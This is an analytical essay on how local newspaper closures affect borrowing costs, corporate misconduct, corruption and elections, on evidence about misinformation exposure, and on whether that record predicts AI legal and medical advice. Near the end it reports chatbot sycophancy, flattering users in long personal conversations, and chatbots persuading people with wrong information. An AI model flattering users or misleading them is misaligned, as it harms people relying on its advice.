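Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* goes well beyond this evidence, and its figure of $1.1 billion a year is best treated as a campaigner's guess. The calculation applies a premium of 8.6 basis points to about 2,000 counties without a daily newspaper. Most of those counties never had a daily in the period, and Gao and colleagues left such counties out of their analysis. The calculation also assumes a premium of five basis points for general obligation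 bonds, more than double the original study's estimate, which was not statistically significant.

### What companies and officials do

Local papers also watch employers. Jonas Heese of Harvard Business School doubted that they do it well, because they need local companies' advertising and many of their readers work for those companies. He told Nieman Reports that he also thought social media or non-profit groups might do it instead. He changed his mind after he and two colleagues set out to test this.

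Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, used a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies for offences including unsafe workplaces, pollution and fraud. They studied 33 closures of daily papers, which affected 1,357 plants, shops and other facilities belonging to publicly listed companies. They measured the change at each facility from the three years before the closure to the three years after it, and compared it with the change at facilities elsewhere. They excluded mergers and papers that only stopped printing daily, so "closure" is defined more strictly here than in the bond study.

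Violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent, which suggests that the offences became more serious. Toxic releases, which companies must report even when they are legal, rose by about 18 percent at the facilities with data.

Heese and colleagues tested in several ways whether economic decline could explain the increase. They compared facilities in the same state and year and, separately, facilities of the same company in the same year. The second comparison rules out company-wide cost-cutting as the explanation. The increase appeared mainly in counties whose only newspaper had closed. Within a county, it appeared mainly at companies that local papers had covered often, whereas a local recession would presumably also have affected companies that got little coverage. Facilities in the affected counties had shown no unusual trend before the closures. When the researchers assigned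 random closing dates to the same newspapers 1,000 times, the effect disappeared.

The 15.2 percent figure is good evidence that penalties rose, but weaker evidence of how much. Most facilities pay no penalty in most years, so the researchers added one dollar to every total in order to take logarithms. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether one counts penalties in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

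The study also covers only listed companies and violations that an agency detected. If newspapers used to tip off inspectors, some offences would go undetected after a closure, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one. The researchers found no significant change in the number of workplace safety inspections after closures, so the agencies don't seem to have caught more offences just by inspecting more often.

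The same problem is worse in research on corruption. *No News is Bad News* (Matherly and Greenwood, 2023) found that federal corruption charges rose by about 7 percent in court districts where a major daily had closed. Charges could rise because officials became more corrupt or because prosecutors caught more of them. Prosecutors told the researchers that corruption was always a top priority and that they could hardly increase their efforts in response to a paper's closure, which favours the explanation that officials became more corrupt.

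But Matherly and Greenwood note that law enforcement uncovers most corruption, and that newspapers mainly publicise it afterwards. Officials may have wrongly believed that nobody would find out. In CJR's *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025), Greenwood admitted that the research couldn't establish why charges rose. One clue was that prosecutors offered more plea deals after closures, perhaps because fewer people were following the cases.

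Elections also change when a newspaper closes, though not always for long. The *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, when a 30-year agreement with its rival expired, so a sudden local slump didn't determine the date. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido's *Do Newspapers Matter* (2012) found that in the Kentucky suburbs where the paper had been strongest, fewer candidates ran for local office the year after the closure, incumbents won more often and turnout fell. Turnout was still low in 2010, but the other effects had faded. Staff cuts can have a similar effect. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) cites California research that found fewer challengers ran for mayor after the city's newspaper cut its staff.

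### How good the old gatekeepers were

Sceptics object that this compares the present with an idealised past. On accuracy they are largely right, since newspapers made many errors and corrected few of them even when they had money and staff. Newspapers also tended to make the same mistakes. In 1948 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* announced that Harry Truman had lost the presidential election. According to a talk reported by the Canadian Journalism Foundation, everyone else had expected him to lose too.

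Editors also left people out. The Kerner Commission, which investigated the American riots of 1967, found that fewer than 5 percent of the country's journalists were Black. In 2004, about 40 years after the events, the *Lexington Herald-Leader* in Kentucky printed a note regretting that it had neglected to cover the civil rights movement. Many places had little coverage to lose. Of the 3,129 counties in Gao and colleagues' data, 1,863 had no daily newspaper at any time between 1996 and 2015, though most of these were small and thinly populated.

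Heese's doubts about advertisers also had a basis. The local press played the story down when the chemical company DuPont, by far the area's largest employer, polluted the area with a toxic chemical called C8. Such cases are compatible with the finding that newspaper closures increase misconduct on average, because a paper may go easy on the town's main employer and still worry managers at other companies.

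Online readers catch mistakes that editors miss. In 2004 the broadcaster CBS aired a report based on memos about George W. Bush's military service. Bloggers quickly pointed out that the typeface looked like a modern word processor's, and CBS later admitted that it couldn't prove the memos were genuine. In 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". A teenager, Darnella Frazier, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck. She posted the video online, whereas thirty years earlier she would have needed an editor to show it.

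In both cases, people already had something to examine, but routine scrutiny of a council requires somebody to look without knowing whether there is anything to find. In Bell, a poor city of about 37,000 people near Los Angeles, the city manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637 in 2010. Officials approved the increases at public meetings. Bell's own newspaper had closed in the late 1990s, and the remaining news media ignored the city for more than a decade, although residents tried for years to interest them. The theft was exposed and stopped only after two reporters from the *Los Angeles Times* asked for the salary contracts.

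Researchers have mostly failed to find a similar effect from the internet. Matherly and Greenwood tracked 352 online news sites and found no effect on the number of corruption cases, according to George Mason University (2024). Gao and colleagues found that closures raised borrowing costs by 6.6 basis points in states with high internet use and by 9 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many early online outlets also served richer areas (GBH, 2018), while corruption like Bell's does the most harm in poorer ones.

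Both data sets end before 2019, and online news has changed since then. Rebuild Local News concedes that newer non-profit sites, such as Spotlight PA in Pennsylvania, may now be scrutinizing officials in newspapers' place. Officials in Harvey, a mostly Black suburb of Chicago, diverted at least $1.7 million of bond money between 2008 and 2010, when the city had been without its own newspaper for decades. In 2021 a resident who had struggled to get basic information about the city founded the *Harvey World Herald*.

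## How much false news reached people and what it did

Editors used to stop some false stories as well as some true ones. After the 2016 American presidential election, many commentators said false stories on social media had swayed people's votes and, later, led them to refuse vaccines. Researchers have since measured how many people saw such stories and, less often, whether the stories had any effect. Some found very little exposure or effect and others found a great deal, partly because they counted different things.

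### What counts as misinformation

Misinformation in the narrow sense means false claims, such as the rumour that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips. The broad sense also includes accurate but misleading claims. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline from early 2021, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The doctor had died, and the headline added that health officials were investigating why. But many readers presumably concluded that the vaccine was dangerous, which a single death can't show.

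Most studies count visits to publishers that fact-checkers consider unreliable, rather than using either definition, because nobody can check millions of articles one by one. For example, *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) defines fake news outlets as sites that look like news publishers but lack their editorial procedures for getting things right. This method counts true stories on unreliable sites as misinformation and misses anything false or misleading in a respectable newspaper.

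### Why people were alarmed

The best-known evidence for alarm about false news is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which studied about 126,000 Twitter "cascades" from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is a tweet that makes a claim and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it. Six fact-checking organisations had ruled on the claims, and their verdicts agreed at least 95 percent of the time. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

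The people who spread false claims had fewer followers and tweeted less, so popular accounts weren't the reason. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that users were still 70 percent more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one. Removing automated accounts didn't change the main results. Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty explained the difference. They compared the rumours with tweets that users could have seen in the previous 60 days, and the false rumours resembled those tweets less than the true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise. This makes sense, because someone who invents a story has more freedom to make it surprising.

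To test whether fact-checkers had picked out unusually spectacular lies, three students checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. The pattern was nearly identical. But both samples consist of rumours, and an ordinary, accurate report on a council budget probably appears in neither, so we can't learn from the study how much of what people read was false.

False news may not generally spread faster than true news. Grinberg and colleagues found that when Twitter users saw a link from a site that matched their politics, they were about as likely to share it whether the site was fake or genuine. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Grinberg and colleagues compared publishers, while the earlier study compared claims.

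During the pandemic, people worried that false claims would put others off vaccines. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested this in two experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing it, they said how willing they were to get a COVID vaccine.

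Seeing one false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the effect didn't vary significantly with people's earlier intentions, age or party. So false health claims can persuade people, but how much harm they did on Facebook depends on how many people saw them.

### How little of it most people saw

Grinberg and colleagues matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and examined the political links in their feeds from August to early December 2016. About 5 percent of the links came from fake news sites, but 1 percent of the accounts received 80 percent of these fake news links. In that group, the median account had almost 4,700 political links a day in its feed, far more than anyone could read, and the researchers thought many of the most active accounts were partly automated. They estimated that everyone else saw an average of about ten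 links from fake news sites in the last month of the campaign. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people see 5 percent of what is in their feeds.

Web browsing shows a similar pattern. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) combined a survey with the browsing histories of about 2,500 Americans for the five weeks around the vote. An estimated 44.3 percent of adults visited at least one untrustworthy site, but such sites supplied only 5.9 percent of the articles people read on serious news. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62 percent of the visits. People in the most conservative tenth read an average of 91 articles from untrustworthy conservative sites.

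*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) repeated the analysis four years later. Only 26.2 percent of Americans visited an untrustworthy site, even though the researchers used a list more than three times as long and included phones. The share fell mainly among people with liberal news diets. Among the tenth with the most conservative news diets, about 85 percent visited such a site in 2016, and that share did not fall significantly by 2020.

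These studies leave out television, where Americans got most of their news. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined television, computer and phone data from 2016 to 2018. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media. About an hour of that was news, more than five-sixths of it on television. Fake news sites took up 0.15 percent of all media time, or roughly 40 seconds a day.

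The percentages depend heavily on what researchers count and what they divide it by:

| What researchers counted | Share | Of what | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time on 98 unreliable sites | 0.15% | All media time, 2016–18 | Allen and colleagues |
| Time on the same sites | about 1% | All news time, 2016–18 | Allen and colleagues |
| Links from 300 fake news sites | 5.0% | Political links in Twitter feeds, 2016 | Grinberg and colleagues |
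| Articles on 490 untrustworthy sites | 5.9% | Articles read on serious news, 2016 | Guess and colleagues |
| Links that fact-checkers flagged | 0.3% | Views of vaccine links on Facebook, early 2021 | VaccineNation |
| Links to low-credibility sites | 5.1% | Views of vaccine links on Facebook, early 2021 | VaccineNation |

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that public debate usually cites how much misinformation people saw without comparing it to everything else they saw. The press widely reported that posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. Far fewer reports mentioned an estimate that those posts made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. In one survey, Americans guessed that 65 percent of the news they saw on social media was misinformation.

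The review also finds little evidence that platforms' algorithms (the software that picks and orders posts) push false material on people who don't want it. In one large experiment, some Facebook and Instagram users had their feeds shown in chronological order for three months. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ordinary feed, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Most of the researchers who wrote the review also helped write studies it relies on, including two of those in the table, so it isn't an entirely independent check. But different teams with different data found similar concentration.

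A tiny share of what people see could still have a large effect, but the evidence on effects is much weaker than the evidence on exposure. Guess and colleagues could rule out only very large effects on voting. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* found no meaningful relationship between seeing posts from the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or votes. This evidence is better because the researchers surveyed the same people more than once, but it covers only one campaign on one platform.

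Laboratory studies don't settle the question either. *The news we use*, a review of psychological experiments on fake news, found that 35.8 percent of them showed people real and fake stories in equal numbers. It cites an experiment in which people who saw mostly real headlines were worse at spotting the fake ones. If that result holds generally, a false story may be more convincing in an ordinary news feed, where most stories are real, than in a laboratory.

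Most of the detailed exposure figures are getting old, and newer ones are harder to get because platforms have since restricted researchers' access to data. The existing figures also cover websites and links much better than video. *Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines* (2025) examined 682 Facebook sources. Among those that mainly covered general news, questionable ones produced about a tenth as much vaccine content as reliable ones. But in a few categories, including lifestyle and weather, all the vaccine content came from questionable sources. The comparison counts posts, so it doesn't show how many people read them.

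Nearly all of this research covers the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect false content to be more common elsewhere because platforms check content less there. In 2020, countries outside the United States received only 13 percent of the hours Facebook spent finding and removing or labelling false and misleading content.

### Persuasion multiplied by exposure

Allen, Watts and Rand estimated how much vaccine links on Facebook changed the people who saw them and how many people saw them, then multiplied the two to estimate the links' total effect.

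The researchers ran their second experiment to find out what made a story persuasive. They showed 10,122 Americans articles from a set of 90 that Facebook users had shared widely, and had other people rate the headlines for qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted the effect on vaccination intentions was how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful. After the researchers accounted for that, whether the headline was true made no significant difference.

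They then predicted the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, when vaccination was getting under way. The view counts came from Facebook. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views.

A rough calculation comes close to the published estimate for flagged links, which CIDRAP reports as a 0.05-point fall in vaccination intentions. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so 8.7 million views is about 0.04 per user. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, as in the first experiment, the average fall across all users would be about 0.06 points.

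Stories that suggested the vaccine was harmful, but that fact-checkers hadn't flagged, did less damage per view than the flagged links. They received hundreds of millions of views, though, and many came from mainstream news outlets. The researchers estimate that these stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as the flagged links. More than 50 million people, over a fifth of Facebook's American users, saw the *Tribune* story about the doctor. If it lowered each of those people's intentions by just one point, it would have lowered the average across all users by more than 0.2 points, at least four times the effect of all the flagged links combined.

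The researchers calculate that about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen these stories. Multiplying 2.3 percent by 233 million gives more than five million, so they presumably allowed for people who intend to get vaccinated but never do.

The total of three million is less certain than the ranking. People in the experiments answered right after reading a headline the researchers showed them, whereas many Facebook users scroll past. Budak and colleagues also note that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly. On the other hand, the data covered only links, so the total leaves out any harm from photos, videos and plain text. Most of these problems affect both flagged and unflagged stories, so they are unlikely to explain a 46-fold difference.

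Few people saw the flagged links, probably in part because Facebook pushed them down in people's feeds. Their low view count therefore doesn't show that outright lies hardly matter. Without the flags, the links would have received more views, though they would have needed roughly 46 times as many to do as much harm as the unflagged stories.

The loss of editors can't explain the *Tribune* story either, because the newspaper had editors. The headline was accurate by a copy editor's standards, but it left out something readers needed to know, which was how many healthy, unvaccinated people of the doctor's age die in any two-week period. Facebook then gave the story a far larger audience than any local paper has.

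### Flags, labels and user notes

American law mostly shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so their efforts against misinformation have been largely voluntary. Fact-checks rarely reached the people who had read the false stories. In autumn 2016 about a quarter of Americans visited a fact-checking site, but of 111 people in Guess and colleagues' sample who had read an article that a fact-check debunked, only three also read the fact-check. Newspaper corrections had the same problem to a lesser degree, since they appeared in the paper that had made the mistake.

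Labels avoid this problem by putting the warning next to the article or link. But *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* found that ratings of news sites did little on average to change what people read and didn't reduce their false beliefs. More than 65 percent of the 968 people whose browsing the researchers tracked hadn't visited any unreliable sites in the two or three weeks before the test. Labels could hardly improve these people's reading, and so few visits to unreliable sites would have made a modest benefit hard to detect.

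Platforms also tried removing false material. Facebook announced in December 2020 that it would take down false claims about COVID vaccines, and extended the policy to other vaccines two months later. Broniatowski et al. (2023) found that Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content but overall engagement with such content didn't fall.

Twitter had similar trouble. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine-sceptical communities produced about 25 percent of the tweets in its sample before the company introduced its pandemic rules and about 60 percent by the end of 2022. Supporters of vaccination may have lost interest after getting their injections, which would raise the sceptics' share regardless of the rules. But most of the sceptical communities also became more active than expected from their earlier trends, so the rules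 didn't silence them.

Platforms' efforts may still have helped. Moore and colleagues found that people had been on Facebook shortly before 15.1 percent of visits to untrustworthy sites in 2016, but only 5.6 percent in 2020. Facebook changed its policies between those years, and the drop is roughly what one would expect if the changes worked, though readers' habits may have changed too.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as X (formerly Twitter) already did. On X, a note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree rate it as helpful. That agreement takes time. A note can reduce sharing once it appears, but often many people have already seen the post.

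User notes may still suit misleading stories better than fact-checks do. A fact-checker who must rule a story true or false can hardly fault the *Tribune* headline, but a user could add the missing death rate. In a 2024 news release from the University of Pennsylvania, Allen said that crowdsourced fact-checking "works surprisingly well" and might be more democratic. She also thought platforms should prioritize checking the accounts with the most followers, which follows from estimating a story's effect by multiplying persuasion by exposure.

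### Views that editors kept out

If most people saw little outright fakery, social media may have changed politics in some other way. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (Public Seminar, 2025), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that it is a democratising technology, because it let the public hear popular opinions that editors and other elites had kept out, "often for good reason". He thinks critics are wrong to treat it mainly as a faulty technology that fills people with false beliefs. He includes himself among the liberals who find the results alarming.

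Williams cites research suggesting that belief in conspiracy theories is no more common now than in the past, only much easier to see. He also cites a European study which found that, on cultural issues such as immigration, the average voter and the average member of parliament were as far apart as the average conservative and socialist members. An editor whose views resembled the politicians' would have left many readers' opinions out of the paper, and right-wing populists gained when people could express those opinions elsewhere.

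Research on web searches supports the part of his argument about demand, since people mostly find unreliable sites by looking for them. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* found that people visited an unreliable site after about nine in ten searches for a particular one, but after fewer than one in 200 other searches.

But real demand for such views can still grow when people discover how many others share them. Williams accepts this, since he says social media "normalizes" popular ideas. He and his critics both think social media has changed how people behave, but they disagree about whether it did so by deceiving them. Counting visits to fake news sites, as some studies do, can't settle that.

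Williams says the old editors could be biased and prone to groupthink, but he credits them with enforcing basic professional standards. He also thinks social media has much improved his own reading by letting him find brilliant, unorthodox writers whom editors would have passed over. This probably benefits mainly people who can already tell such writers from cranks.

His pessimism is mostly about politics. He argues that people reason fairly well about immediate practical matters but badly about distant political questions, where they have little reason to get the answer right. Vaccination is a difficult case for this view because the decision directly affected people's own health, yet a single headline changed some people's intentions in the experiments.

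## Does the news record carry over to law and medicine?

Legal and medical questions are mostly immediate and practical, the kind Williams thinks people reason about fairly well. A tenant who misreads an eviction notice may lose her home, whereas a voter who believes a false story about a senator loses very little. This is one reason to doubt that what happened to news will happen to legal and medical advice. But several writers have found journalism, law and medicine similar enough to discuss together, and some did so long before chatbots.

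### Who has compared them

In 2008, Eysenbach's *Medicine 2.0* described health professionals as "gatekeepers" and gave two examples of disintermediation: patients who search the web for information and travellers who book flights without a travel agent. It also described a third arrangement, "apomediation", in which people rely more on guidance from other network users than from experts.

Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, discuss doctors, lawyers and journalists together. They describe a "grand bargain" in which society lets professions provide certain services, often exclusively, and trusts them in return to look after the relevant expertise. They expect machines to do more and more of the professions' work. One of their early examples is a 1988 program that told users when, under a British law on hidden damage, it was too late to bring a claim. The leading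 expert on that law helped build the program, and its users no longer had to consult him.

More recently, MultiLingual's *The Rise of AI and the Fall of the Gatekeeper* suggested that AI's effect on access to lawyers, tax advisers and doctors could be as profound as that of the printing press or the internet. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, Fang thinks the forces changing journalism affect every sector whose main product is knowledge.

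These writers mostly look forward to wider access. None of them argues that because news suffered measurable damage, legal and medical advice probably will too. That is a further inference, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Bypassing editors made news less reliable and made the people who supply it less accountable.
2. It did so through identifiable mechanisms.
3. AI lets people bypass lawyers and doctors, and the same mechanisms are at work.
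4. Legal and medical advice should therefore become less reliable and less accountable in similar ways.

The evidence for premise 1 is much better on accountability than on accuracy. The news record therefore supports more confident forecasts about whether anyone will be held accountable for bad AI legal or medical advice than about how often that advice will be wrong.

Premise 2 is better supported, since the loss of the cross-subsidy and the rise of platforms that select stories without checking them are both well documented. Losing advertisers probably hurt newspapers more than losing readers did, because advertisers had supplied most of the money. So in law and medicine, it may matter more which paying customers leave than how many people ask a chatbot for advice.

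### What makes one case a guide to another

In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. It reasoned that the manufacturer had to take reasonable care because the consumer couldn't examine the contents first. Judges extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but not to a defective crane, because the workman it injured had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. The judges based these decisions on whether the injured person had a chance to inspect the thing, even though a lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

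The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses these cases as examples of reasoning by analogy and explains why counting similarities doesn't work. Resemblances are easy to find, which is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that each one adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it is irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Yet it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to gather in groups because swans of the same colour often do.

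The philosopher Mary Hesse set out an analogy as a table, with the known case in one column and the case to be predicted in the other. Similarities run across the table, and causes run down each column. She required the two cases to share observable features, which had to be causally connected to the outcome in the known case. She rejected an analogy if there was a compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the other case, or if the known differences included anything essential to the causal connection. Physicists, for example, had compared heat to a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that the total amount of heat can change.

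Paul Bartha considers these conditions too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without appealing to causes, and whether a difference is essential depends on what one wants to infer. He asks for a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the known case. He also asks for reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two.

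A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument, as one of the encyclopedia's examples shows. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so something might live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But because cold makes life harder, the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on Mars then than for life there now.

John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each analogy depends on particular facts about the cases. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula exists. The comparison of newspapers with law and medicine therefore has to be checked one mechanism at a time. For example, it would matter a good deal if law firms used simple, profitable work to pay for difficult work, as newspapers did, and if chatbots were taking the simple work. The news record doesn't carry over merely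 because scholars call editors, lawyers and doctors "gatekeepers", or because all three tend to be well educated and dismissive of amateurs.

Even a sound analogy may show only that an idea is worth testing. Darwin thought the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", and he then looked for facts that the theory explained. Similarly, the news record can suggest ideas about AI legal and medical advice that are worth testing, but it can do little to show that they are true.

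### Harm to the user, and licences

People have more reason to check advice about a dose than a news report about the council, because a wrong dose mostly harms the person who takes it, while the whole town shares the harm when a reader believes a false report. Sometimes they can also find out quickly whether the advice was any good. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, describes how his father, who has diabetes, asks a chatbot why his blood sugar is still high after a long walk. His father may well be able to tell from his next few readings whether the explanation was useful.

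But much professional advice is a credence good, meaning that people can't easily judge its quality even after they use it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she has no claim against her employer, she will probably never learn that she had one. She has good reason to check the answer but no easy way to do it. Bad advice can also hurt people other than the user, such as a child whose parent asks about symptoms or a defendant who has to pay to fight a hopeless lawsuit. Personal risk should therefore protect people best when mistakes show up quickly, as with blood sugar, and hardly at all when they stay hidden.

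A bigger difference is that law and medicine require licences. *MultiLingual* expects human professionals to remain essential where regulation requires them. That should protect some of lawyers' and doctors' income in a way that newspapers' income was not protected.

The web already provides a test case in medicine. *Transformative Impact of the Internet on the Boundaries for the Physician Profession* describes how the early web gave patients health information from authorities and companies, and how later sites let patients exchange it with one another. Doctors lost much of their control over information in those decades but kept their control over action, and the profession has survived. So premise 3 is weak wherever the law requires a professional's permission, and stronger where people only need information.

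### One company behind every answer

Anyone could publish online, but a chatbot's answers all come from a model that one company trained. Fang argues that platforms only ranked and distributed other people's articles, while an AI system interprets and recomposes them into an answer, which gives it a kind of "editorial agency". *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026) contrasts a search for Thomas Jefferson, which returns 40,000 results, with a chatbot, which returns a single answer. In the terms of *Medicine 2.0*, a patient who turns from her doctor to a chatbot has replaced one middleman with another, so "disintermediation" is a slightly misleading word for the change.

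A single company that provides the answers is easy to identify, unlike most anonymous posters, and can correct a mistake for all future users at once. But its mistakes can also reach more people than one doctor's. If one doctor in 100 wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, about one patient in 100 is misinformed, but if a popular chatbot consistently makes that mistake, everyone who asks it is misinformed. Correcting the chatbot doesn't help people who have already taken the pills, just as newspaper corrections seldom reached the readers who needed them.

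A company that writes the answers also has commercial reasons to get them right, and Williams uses this to argue against the whole pessimistic comparison with news.

### Williams's case for technocratic chatbots

Williams published *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* in March 2026, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He had argued earlier that social media shifted influence from experts to popular opinion. He now argues that chatbots are "technocratising". *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as saying that they "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

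His main reason is that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and partisan or false answers would make the product worse. Dangerous answers could also damage a company's reputation or get it sued. Kotran adds that the companies build their models mainly for businesses, including law firms and banks, which need accurate answers.

Williams also thinks chatbots explain things better than many experts do. Someone who suspects that vaccines cause autism can raise one doubt after another, and the chatbot will go through the evidence on each without getting tired or annoyed. Human experts can be condescending, which makes people defensive.

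Matthews offers a similar theory in *Pro-social media*. He distinguishes media that make people's views of the world diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from media that make them converge, such as American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s. He thinks chatbots belong with television, because a chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. He noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, contradicted many conservatives on X about whether a woman shot by an immigration agent had been trying to run him over.

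If Williams is right, the analogy with news fails in an important way. Anyone can now publish news without going through a trained editor, but an AI system giving advice would still mostly repeat what professionals think. Its advice could therefore be more reliable than an individual professional's.

The best evidence for his view comes from fact-checking. In an essay republished by Asia Times, Noah Smith cites research by Renault and colleagues on about 1.7 million requests that X users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, fairly close to the 64 percent rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much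 as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

Other figures from the same research fit his theory less well. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. They would probably have agreed more often if both were simply passing on what experts think, though there may have been no expert opinion on some of those posts. AI has also improved a great deal since 2025, so the agreement rates are probably out of date.

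Language Log reports that John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used survey data on political opinion from the Cooperative Election Study to argue that social media is populist and polarising while AI has the opposite effect. Kotran calls this work a simulation, so it presumably estimates how chatbots would affect opinion and doesn't follow people who changed their minds.

Hvylya reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of chatbots.

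Another difficulty is that nearly all the evidence concerns public questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, which have the same answer for everybody. But whether a particular man should stop taking a drug depends on his kidneys and on what other drugs he takes, which he may not have mentioned. A chatbot could correctly state everything that doctors agree on and still advise him badly because it didn't ask about these things. So Williams's argument should work better for general information than for advice to one person.

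### Checking the experts

In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) says experts have "intellectual market power" when their audience finds it hard to evaluate their claims. He expects AI to reduce that power and weaken experts' authority. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. One of Raoult's early studies didn't assign treatment at random and excluded several treated patients with poor outcomes from the final analysis. Another had no control group. Most people couldn't have spotted these flaws, but Page asked ChatGPT about the drug and got a clear answer in plain English.

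The example is a little too easy, because Page asked in 2026, after years of research and the retraction of Raoult's first paper. In March 2020 a chatbot would have had much less evidence to draw on. Still, the flaws were visible in the studies themselves, and a good chatbot might have pointed them out.

Page and Williams can both be right. A chatbot may spread expert consensus while making it easier to doubt any one expert. This could help with credence goods, because a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation can ask a chatbot whether most surgeons would. Newspaper readers gained something similar when bloggers began to check reporters' documents, but few readers had to decide whether to pay a bill or consent to an operation based on what a reporter wrote.

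### Flattery, uniformity and control

Matthews's main doubt about his own theory is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. He suspects that serious cases are rare and arise after long conversations, and that the threat of paying damages will push companies to fix the problem, but he admits he doesn't know. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald argues that advertising would make sycophancy worse, because a company that earns money from attention gains by flattering people into staying. Its writers blame the business model more than the technology.

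Flattery is probably a more serious problem for personal advice than for public facts, because the user supplies the evidence and usually prefers one conclusion. A man convinced that his neighbour has stolen two feet of his garden will describe the fence in a way that supports his claim. Elihu Root estimated that half of a decent lawyer's practice was telling such people to stop, whereas a chatbot that agrees with them encourages them to continue. Legal and medical problems also tend to produce the long, personal conversations that worry Matthews.

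Another objection is that chatbots make people think alike. Smith cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. He mostly welcomes this as a cure for polarisation, but adds that people can all agree and still be wrong. He also cites Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that chatbots persuade people with masses of information, much of it wrong. Network television had a related fault. Matthews recalls that in 1961 CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation, and that the same opinions were acceptable a few years later.

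In medicine and law, uniformity does the most harm to people with unusual problems. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explain that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model may also give no sign that it is handling a case badly. A patient with a rare disease could therefore get a confident answer that suits a common one. If other chatbots learned from similar material, a second opinion from one of them may repeat the error. A second doctor can also make the same error, but may be less likely to if she trained somewhere else.

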